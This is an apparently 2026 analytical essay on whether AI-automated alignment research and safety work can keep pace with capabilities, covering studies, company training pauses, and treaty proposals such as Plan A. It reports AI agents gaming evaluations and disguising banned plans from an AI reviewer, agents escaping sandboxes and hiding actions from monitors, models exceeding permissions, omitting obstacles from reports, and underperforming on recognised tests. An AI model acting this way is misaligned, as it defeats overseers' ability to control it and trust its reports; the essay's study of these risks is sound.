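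The study also shows why developers would have to watch automated researchers closely. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In eight, an agent tried to get a banned plan past the AI reviewer by disguising it. None of the cheating affected the main results. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

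A further test was closer to the actual plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet was improving the model's performance on the same sort of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The two models were also very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index. The test is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the supervisor were far less capable than the model it was aligning.

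Anthropic's blog published the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the findings more accurately because it includes the word "well-characterized". Each of these failures already had a name, a definition and several benchmarks.

### Research that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, which have clear measures of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, because training an agent to satisfy its judges would teach it to make the mistakes they miss.

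Capability research has relatively few tasks of this kind, because its results show up in a model's scores. Alignment researchers can't safely test what a powerful model would do if it could take over, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and small misaligned models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. An agent can do much of the work on the substitutes, but it can't make that judgement easier to check.

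Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that doubles the odds that a new model is honest rather than scheming. If the papers are independent and the developer starts from even odds, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten share an assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times higher, even if each paper is otherwise sound. Copies of the same AI model would be especially likely to share assumptions, and they could produce far more papers than anyone had time to compare.

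Human scientists make errors like these too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science often recovers from bad judgement because researchers keep testing their ideas against the world. Alignment researchers may be unable to recover this way if the decisive test of their ideas is the release of a system that nobody can stop.

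*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how today's agents handle research that is less measurable. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and gave them scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

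The agents did all the engineering without human help. They proposed approaches much like the ones the human authors had taken, but rejected them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their $3,000. AI reviewers never recommended accepting their drafts and spotted many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The agents seem to have lacked judgement about what was worth doing, rather than technical skill or information about what was wrong.

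The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and got similar results. However, developers have released stronger models since.

Even so, the two studies are useful to compare because both relied mainly on the same model, Opus 4.8. It beat the ideas of experienced researchers when it could get a score every half hour, but it produced work that experts rejected when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The hard part of alignment looks more like the second task, and the results will be harder to judge. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers could judge the papers well because they had already spent months on the same questions, which nobody will have done for a problem that only superhuman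 researchers can solve.

### When both kinds of research speed up

Suppose that at human speed, capability researchers need another 30 months to build a system that could take over, and alignment researchers need another 60 months to be ready for it. If AI makes both groups ten times faster, the dangerous system arrives after three months and the alignment methods after six. The delay shrinks from 30 months to three, but in both cases the alignment work is only half finished when the system arrives.

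More generally, let C be the time capability research would take at human speed and A the time alignment research would take. If AI speeds them up by factors of c and a, alignment is ready in time only if:

A ÷ a < C ÷ c

In this example, alignment research has to speed up more than twice as much as capability research. A developer could help by assigning most of its AI researchers to safety, and an agreed slowdown would help by reducing c. Without a measure like these, speeding up all research equally leaves alignment proportionally as far behind as before.

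Alignment research could also gain less from AI because people have to check it. Suppose six of its 60 months consist of human checking that AI can't speed up. A tenfold speedup shrinks the other 54 months to 5.4, so the research takes 11.4 months. Even with infinitely fast AI researchers, it would take six months, twice the three available. Capability research also has slow parts, such as long training runs. If three of its 30 months can't be shortened, it takes 5.7 months, and alignment research finishes 5.7 months too late.

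Chen and colleagues themselves think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try so many methods because each took only half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. An agent running 150 trials one after another would need about three days if each trial took half an hour, and well over a year if each took three days.

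An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests that ideas AI agents find quickly may still need a lot of work before they help with a company's real models, which could be another source of delay. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than they are. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of one meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, using Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They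 suspect that they applied the idea badly.

### Months or years

Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take years rather than months, even with expert-level AI help, because delays would add up. He told 80,000 Hours that developers may change the basic design of their systems several times on the way to superintelligence, and do several training runs with each design. They will probably have to stop more than once to reassess, and perhaps start again. If safety measures require extra computing power, each training run will also take longer.

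He thinks even the billion AI researchers in his best case might need a few years, although at a hundred times human speed each would get through 25 years of thinking in three months. His estimate is reasonable if thinking is not the main obstacle, because a clever researcher can't make a training run finish early and may not notice a failure that a model is hiding. His argument that most things take more than three months is less convincing, because it relies on experience of people working at human speed. Overall, he does not expect the problem to be solved in time.

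Barak doubts the plan for a different reason. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he supports using AI for safety research but says an "AI scientist" will not solve the problem. The plan seems to assume that developers will have an expert AI researcher for a while before anyone uses powerful agents for important work. Barak expects no such period, because he thinks AI will improve unevenly and companies will use it as it improves. He has been right so far, since companies already sell capable agents, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not yet produce a publishable paper.

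Barak adds that even a brilliant idea from an AI scientist would need systems that can put it to use, which people have to build in advance. An AI system that finds security flaws in software is much less helpful if there is no safe way to distribute fixes. People can also be slow to act on what they know. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

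The MD5 example may exaggerate the problem for alignment, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and each could adopt a better method in its next training run. The example is a better guide to how long banks, hospitals and governments would take to protect themselves against a misaligned system. If Barak is right that safety requires many layers of protection, automated researchers could quickly improve some of them and still leave people exposed.

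### Resolution's bet on mathematics

Irving shares many of these doubts but thinks alignment theory may be unusually easy to automate. He told 80,000 Hours that theory is potentially "more automatable than empirics" because a computer can check a proof. An agent working on a theorem would get clear feedback, as Chen and colleagues' agents did from benchmarks. In the formula above, theory might raise a more than it raises c.

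This is a large part of the plan for Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how AI systems learn. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, though $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI agents.

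Resolution wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. It plans to pursue several lines of research at once, including debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. Researchers might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, but the proof would be useless if training never led the systems to that strategy. So Resolution also wants to study how models learn and when during training developers can best influence them.

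Another line of research concerns personas, the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing. Irving described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and the model also began to praise dictators. Good behaviour seems to spread in a similar way. If theorists understood which traits go together and how training changes them, developers might be able to preserve a model's good character as it became superhuman. Dalrymple hopes that something like this is already happening, but Irving wants a theory that would predict when it will happen.

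According to Resolution, no single line of research is likely to succeed. If five lines each had an independent 10% chance, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would work. The chance would be lower if they shared a weakness. Irving would also consider it useful to prove that a popular method can't work, since developers could then stop relying on it.

The main difficulty is that a computer can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and will have to be tested by experiment. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best researchers still have better judgement about this than AI systems do. Automated proofs could therefore remove a lot of the work but leave people with the kind of fuzzy decision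 that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Irving's hope depends partly on how exact a solution has to be. He thinks there is a chance if developers can get a system's goals roughly right and later generations of systems tend to correct the remaining errors, but he told 80,000 Hours that "we're not going to make it" if developers have to hit a very precise target.

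## Does alignment work that falls short still buy time?

Researchers who expect their alignment work to fall short may still have a reason to continue. If the work delays the date when AI becomes dangerous, people will have longer to negotiate, prepare defences or find a better method. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, adds that even if every route to survival will fail, people should want the disaster to come later.

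Buying time would make alignment research worthwhile even if no one finishes it. But this argument holds only if the research slows AI down, and some people who take the dangers seriously think much of it speeds AI up.

### What the 2026 pauses delayed

Safety work causes delay most directly when researchers find something bad enough to make a developer stop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, so it could strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to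 Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, and by the end of September OpenAI had released three new models. The pause may have helped in another way, though, because OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

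Anthropic's test models had also got into other organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. The training pause covered only the riskier environments, so it probably delayed Anthropic's next models by less time than it lasted.

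OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model in training got onto the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

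Outsiders cannot yet say how well the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the patches.

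GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of ordinary testing causing delay. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The fault came partly from an intended improvement. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up easily at obstacles.

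OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The earlier model was due in October, so customers got an improved Astra about two to seven weeks late. The new model tended to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a fault much like one of those that had held back GPT-6.1.

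The danger date probably moved by even less. A model can speed up AI research as soon as a company's own researchers have it, and OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 internally before releasing it. The company could also keep training new models from the base of the one it had shelved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model could speed up AI development.

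OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, but even a complete stop of that length might not delay danger by 25 days. The danger date depends on whichever developer gets there first:

D = min(D₁, D₂, D₃, …)

Suppose one company would finish building a system able to take over on day 100, and its closest rival would finish one on day 110. If only the leader pauses for 25 days, the first such system arrives on day 110, a delay of just 10 days. If the rival also paused for 25 days, the delay would be the full 25 days.

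The changes OpenAI made during the pauses may cause a more lasting delay. It says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Unlike a two-week pause, a stricter standard can slow every later training run. But OpenAI has not said how much the standards slow its work, and a company has reasons to emphasise what it gives up for safety.

A test or monitor also buys no time if people ignore it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A rule about who has to stop the agents, and how quickly, would have helped more than better detection.

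### Results that give people a reason to stop

A research result can also cause delay by showing that a safety method doesn't work. Irving thinks that finding a fundamental obstacle to an alignment method could justify slowing down, moving effort to other methods or ruling out an unsafe way of training.

Specific evidence may change minds. In a 2024 interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that industries have accepted unprofitable demands from governments during wars because everyone understood there was an emergency. AI had no such emergency, he said, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Since the incidents of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have said it would make sense to pace AI development, according to Bloomberg.

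But developers have also gone ahead after discouraging results. Evidence that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring should make a company doubt a method it relies on. OpenAI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and released both models. Mowshowitz says the company does not seem to have a plan to fix the problem, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

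So far, the companies seem readier to stop after a break-in than after evidence that a safeguard is weakening. A break-in harms someone at a known time, whereas a weakening safeguard may still work well enough for the next release. Developers can also respond to most bad results by making a small change and testing again. That would be harder with a proof that a whole family of methods must fail, unless they could show that the proof's assumptions don't fit their systems.

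Who presents the result also matters. At the UK AI Security Institute, Irving found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign officials took work by METR or Apollo Research more seriously when the institute combined it with its own research. An alarming result from a small nonprofit may therefore buy little time unless a government repeats it.

### Rules that others can check

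Companies or governments that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping their word. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban on anything more powerful than current systems would have a fuzzy boundary. Shared tests could make it clearer. For example, an agreement might forbid training a model beyond a certain score on hacking or research tasks until its developer had shown that particular safeguards worked.

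Better tests would also make such an agreement easier to enforce. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly breaking it, and inspectors would catch the company with probability p and make it pay a penalty L. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If inspectors catch 30% of violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times what the company would gain. If they catch 80%, a penalty of just over a quarter of the gain is enough. Governments may be able to agree on the smaller penalty even if they could never agree on the larger one.

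Developers have made little progress towards shared standards. Each company largely sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, soon after finding that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the rules were written when models were much weaker. But a rival has little reason to slow down in return for a promise that OpenAI can revise on its own.

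Tests of a model's behaviour are also an unreliable basis for a treaty, because models increasingly recognise tests and may underperform on them. Counting chips is more reliable than testing behaviour. The specialised chips that developers use to train large models are scarce and very hard to make, so Cappelen and colleagues consider chip monitoring a promising way to enforce a ban. Alignment research contributes little to chip monitoring, but it would matter more when governments had to decide whether a new system was safe enough to let training resume.

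### Safeguards that raise the danger level

Better safeguards could delay danger even if AI kept improving at the same rate. If developers get better at containing their models, it will take a more capable system to defeat those safeguards, and that system will arrive later.

The time gained depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every T months, and a safeguard means that a system must be m times as capable to succeed, then:

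time gained = T × log₂(m)

If AI capability doubles every four months, a safeguard that makes takeover four times as demanding gives two doublings, or eight months, of extra time. If AI research accelerates until capability doubles every two months, the same safeguard gives only four months. Nobody can measure how much more demanding a real safeguard makes takeover, but the calculation shows why a fixed improvement in security gains less time the faster AI progresses.

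OpenAI's work during the September pause is a small example. OpenAI repaired flaws through which its agents had been able to escape, so a later model would need to find a harder way out. OpenAI says only that its agents found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Routes that are difficult to exploit may remain, and a stronger model might be able to use them.

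One company's safeguards do not protect people from another company's models, but fixing flaws in widely used software can. One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a compression tool that many popular web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. Anyone who installs the update is slightly better protected against every AI system and against human hackers.

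OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as models do. The capability level at which models become dangerous could then keep rising as models become more capable. But the safeguards would also depend on the good behaviour of the models that run them, so they would be least reliable if alignment had failed in all of the models.

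### How safety work can speed AI up

The strongest objection is that safety work also makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work reduces some kinds of risk but also makes superintelligence far more practical as a business. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the technique made ChatGPT much more polite. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a race that has drawn in enormous amounts of money and talent.

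This is good evidence that an alignment technique can bring danger closer, but it doesn't show by how much. Companies had a financial reason to make their chatbots polite, so somebody would probably have found a similar method. If that would have taken another six months, safety researchers brought the race forward by six months at most. They may also have brought forward some alignment research that requires capable models.

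More fundamentally, Nielsen doubts that alignment buys useful time because he thinks the main danger comes from the destructive power that superintelligence would make available, whoever controls it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with making pandemic viruses. If AI companies get better at alignment while governments remain unprepared for such weapons, everyone will reach the dangerous period sooner and no better prepared.

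Nielsen is not against aligning AI. In a postscript, he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer may need stronger arms to reach the Olympics, but one who trains only their arms will end up a worse swimmer. He suggests people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or strengthens governance and defence elsewhere. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

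Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, goes further. He supports a pause in AI development, and he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he would probably also press a button to halt research on automated alignment and scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of more capable ones. He complains, in part, that companies can use this research to look responsible while avoiding harder questions about what they are building.

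Casper's main argument is a version of the Jevons paradox. The economist Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase how much coal people burned in total, because people used engines more when they were cheaper to run. Casper thinks that if alignment research makes powerful AI seem less risky to build, companies will build more of it, and the total risk may rise.

Suppose companies release ten powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%. If safety research halves the risk from each system but companies feel safe enough to release 30, the total rises to about 14%. It would fall if they released fewer than 20. Casper says he struggles to see how AI could *not* be in the first situation, but nobody has measured how strongly developers respond to a lower risk.

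There is also a tension in the evidence for this view. If companies are racing so hard that they barely consider the risk of misalignment, making AI safer won't lead them to build much more of it, but they also won't slow down much when a test goes badly. If companies do respond to risk, they will slow down after a bad result, but they will also build more as AI gets safer. Anyone who believes that safety tests buy a lot of time should therefore take Casper's argument seriously. The short pauses of 2026 suggest that companies respond to risk, though not very strongly.

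Casper's preference also depends on his optimism about alignment. He puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10% and thinks the technical problem is solvable enough in practice. He worries more about irresponsible companies and concentrated power. He points out that researchers had understood the causes of several notorious 2025 failures, such as ChatGPT's extreme flattery and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler, since 2023. For someone who thinks alignment is very hard, ending the research would mean giving up on the readiness date. Casper's plan would be especially dangerous if governments adopted only half of it, stopping alignment research without agreeing on a pause.

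He makes an exception for work that removes abilities from a model. For instance, a developer might remove a model's knowledge of how to build certain weapons and make it hard for anyone to teach it again. This work makes the model less powerful in areas where power is dangerous, so it gives a company much less reason to build something stronger.

### The Crucial Scenario

Safety work could also leave us less time by preventing accidents that would have frightened people into stopping AI development. Cappelen and colleagues describe this possibility in their Crucial Scenario. In 2030, somebody develops an AI system that can destroy a small city, but a safety technology prevents it from doing so. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop AI from becoming more capable. By 2040, developers have built a system that gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity. Without the 2030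 safety technology, the loss of a city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

Accidents have changed what people are willing to build. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979 made it much harder to build nuclear plants in the United States, even though it injured nobody. However, cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban on the machines responsible.

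Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to an AI ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Larger accidents are more persuasive than small ones but also rarer. The Hugging Face attack fits this account quite well. AI agents clearly carried it out, but the harm was small, and OpenAI could respond by fixing its security. The attack led to a few weeks of pauses but no ban.

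One can try to calculate whether an accident would do more good than harm. Suppose an accident that killed 100,000 people would raise the chance of a lasting ban by five percentage points, and that the ban would reduce the risk of extinction by 20 points. The accident would then reduce that risk by one point, equivalent to saving 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today. By this reasoning, people should let almost any accident happen if it has a small chance of causing a ban.

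That should make people suspicious of the calculation. The deaths are the only part of it anyone could be sure of, because nobody knows how much an accident would affect the chance of a ban, or even in which direction. A government might respond to a disaster by putting its army in charge of AI and trying to beat its rivals. If this lowered the chance of a ban by five percentage points, the accident would do harm equivalent to another 80 million deaths, on top of the people it killed.

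There are other reasons not to welcome accidents. An accident involving a very capable system might be impossible to contain, and humanity might not recover from it. Safety researchers would also lose the public's trust, and deserve to, if they let people die to influence policy. And the tools that would have saved the city might be early versions of ones needed later, so abandoning them could leave people less prepared in 2040 as well.

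Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since they accept that preventing a given accident would avoid its direct harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", or working to ensure that any accident or near-accident leads to restrictions on dangerous research. This could mean blaming the whole industry rather than a few careless companies. They also see a case for making companies pay for harm afterwards instead of requiring a licence before release, partly because liability would prevent fewer accidents. That suggestion is harder to accept, since a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody would be left to compensate if humanity went extinct.

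A near-accident would be a better route to a ban than a disaster, because nobody has to die. In the Crucial Scenario, a system tries to destroy a city and fails, yet the public does nothing. If investigators published a full account of the attempt, it might create some of the fear that leads to a ban. The authors acknowledge that a near-accident could be enough. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack show how investigators can write such an account, although a near-accident will probably always move people less than a destroyed city.

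### Which work buys time

Safety work tends to slow developers down when it finds faults and to let them continue once the faults are fixed. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found that the model exceeded its permissions, and went ahead with the release once it judged that a later version behaved well enough.

Independent testing, investigations of incidents and proofs that a method can't work are therefore the most likely to buy time, as long as the results reach people who can stop a project. Containment and the removal of dangerous abilities can also delay danger, because they make a takeover harder without making a model much more attractive to customers. Research that makes models more obedient, pleasant or reliable at paid work is the most likely to reduce the time available.

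Scalable oversight and automated alignment research are the hardest to judge. They could give companies the confidence to build systems they would otherwise have feared, as Casper expects, but they are also among the main hopes for aligning those systems. A method that made dangerous systems arrive one month sooner and alignment ready three months sooner would still improve the odds. Someone who thinks alignment has a real chance of being ready in time can accept that trade, but someone who is sure it will come too late expects only to lose a month, and so has more reason to support the people who find faults than the people who fix them.

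## How much would extra time help, and what would it cost?

Extra time would help a lot if alignment were nearly solved when dangerous AI arrived, and hardly at all if a solution were still fifty years away. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but a simple calculation shows how much someone who is very unsure should expect extra time to help.

For illustration, suppose someone thinks alignment will take between 1 and 100 years of research, and spreads their guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale. They would then consider 1 to 10 years as likely as 10 to 100. The chance of being ready by year T would be:

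P(ready by T) = log₁₀(T) ÷ 2

This gives a 24% chance by year 3, 30% by year 4, 56% by year 13 and 57% by year 14. The fourth year adds about six percentage points, but the fourteenth adds less than two. On this assumption, extra time helps most early on, because every doubling of the time adds the same 15 points and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Different assumptions about alignment give different answers. If solving it were equally likely to take any number of years from 1 to 100, each year of delay would add one percentage point to the chance of success, however early or late it came. Someone sure that alignment needs at least 20 years should see no value in moving a deadline from year 4 to year 5, and should want a delay of decades. A one-in-five chance that the problem has no solution would shrink all the gains in the first example by a fifth.

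The formula counts years of research, which may differ from calendar years. Suppose researchers have done three years' work and get one more year, in which AI systems help them do ten years' work. That would bring the total to 13 years' work and raise their chance from 24% to 56%. If companies spent most of that year making AI more capable and did only half a year's alignment work, the chance would rise to just 27%. A tenfold speed-up may be too optimistic, since AI agents still struggle with research that nobody can score. But the example shows that the value of a delay depends heavily on when it comes and how people use it.

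### From a few months to a decade

Irving distinguishes three levels of government action. The first is building defences against engineered diseases, hacking and AI persuasion, which any government can do without waiting for others. The second is a pause of at least a few months when a company is about to train an especially dangerous model, so that the company can move people and computing power to safety work. The third is a treaty under which several countries slow down for longer. Irving wants governments to try all three and see how far they get.

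In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a slowdown that would give an extra year or two. Under the formula, if superintelligence were four years away, one extra year would raise the chance of being ready from 30% to 35%, and two would raise it to 39%. Ten extra years would raise it to 57%, so the first two would provide about a third of the benefit. OpenAI's 25 days of training pauses would have added only about 0.4 percentage points, even if they had postponed danger by the full 25 days.

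### A deal to wait until 2040

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

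According to 80,000 Hours, the deal has four principles:

1. The two governments buy time by forbidding an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which automated AI researchers rapidly build better and better successors.
2. Developers publish what they do in the data centres where they train their leading models, including their training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private.
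3. AI spreads widely, so that companies in several countries reach similar levels and no project gets far ahead.
4. Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The governments would first find nearly all existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. In the early 2030s they would gradually raise a shared limit on what AI systems could do. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it when systems were as good as the best human experts, and use vast numbers of those systems for alignment research.

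Because these systems might not be fully aligned, they would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would constantly test the security. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the pause would come before anyone builds one. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

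This puts most of the delay where the earlier example suggests it would be most useful, after AI can speed up alignment research but before it becomes too powerful to contain. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted the plan, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he likens to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

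Governments probably won't adopt Plan A. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the range of their individual estimates as 3 to 15%.

### Could a country cheat?

Plan A relies on monitoring AI chips, which only a handful of companies design and only a few factories produce. Large data centres use as much electricity as a power station can generate, so they are hard to hide. Sales records would help inspectors trace smaller groups of chips. Kokotajlo's group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars, and adding it to new data centres would raise their cost by 0.1 to 1%.

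A country could still hide the other 1.5% and secretly train a dangerous model. The group calculates that this would take more than a decade. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would both stay hidden and win. One reader replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is a good reason to expect some cheating, but not to expect it to succeed.

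Friedman has more basic doubts. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in a year or two, but Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Even perfect monitoring could only show that a country had broken the rules, without giving it a reason to keep accepting them as its leaders, its technology and the balance of power changed.

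Friedman also doubts that the United States and China could agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China's leaders would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as an attempt to hold their country back. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

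Kokotajlo has moved somewhat towards a gradual approach. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The delay could then begin before the hardest negotiations. But an American president would still need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and Friedman thinks Kokotajlo gives them too little attention.

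### A faster race if the deal fails

Agreements like this often don't last. Alexander notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, the plan itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

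If Plan A collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it, because the agreement holds back improvements in software but lets countries keep building data centres. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also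 immediately use all the published algorithms that the governments had banned.

Plan A proposes enforcing the deal through *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept authorising them. If one country broke the deal, the other could quickly destroy or disable most of the violator's computing power without attacking its home territory.

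Forethought doubts that a country would detect cheating quickly enough, and is even less sure that it would carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, and the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might prefer to join the race instead. Forethought suggests that the two sides could program reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres automatically, although a false alarm could then be disastrous.

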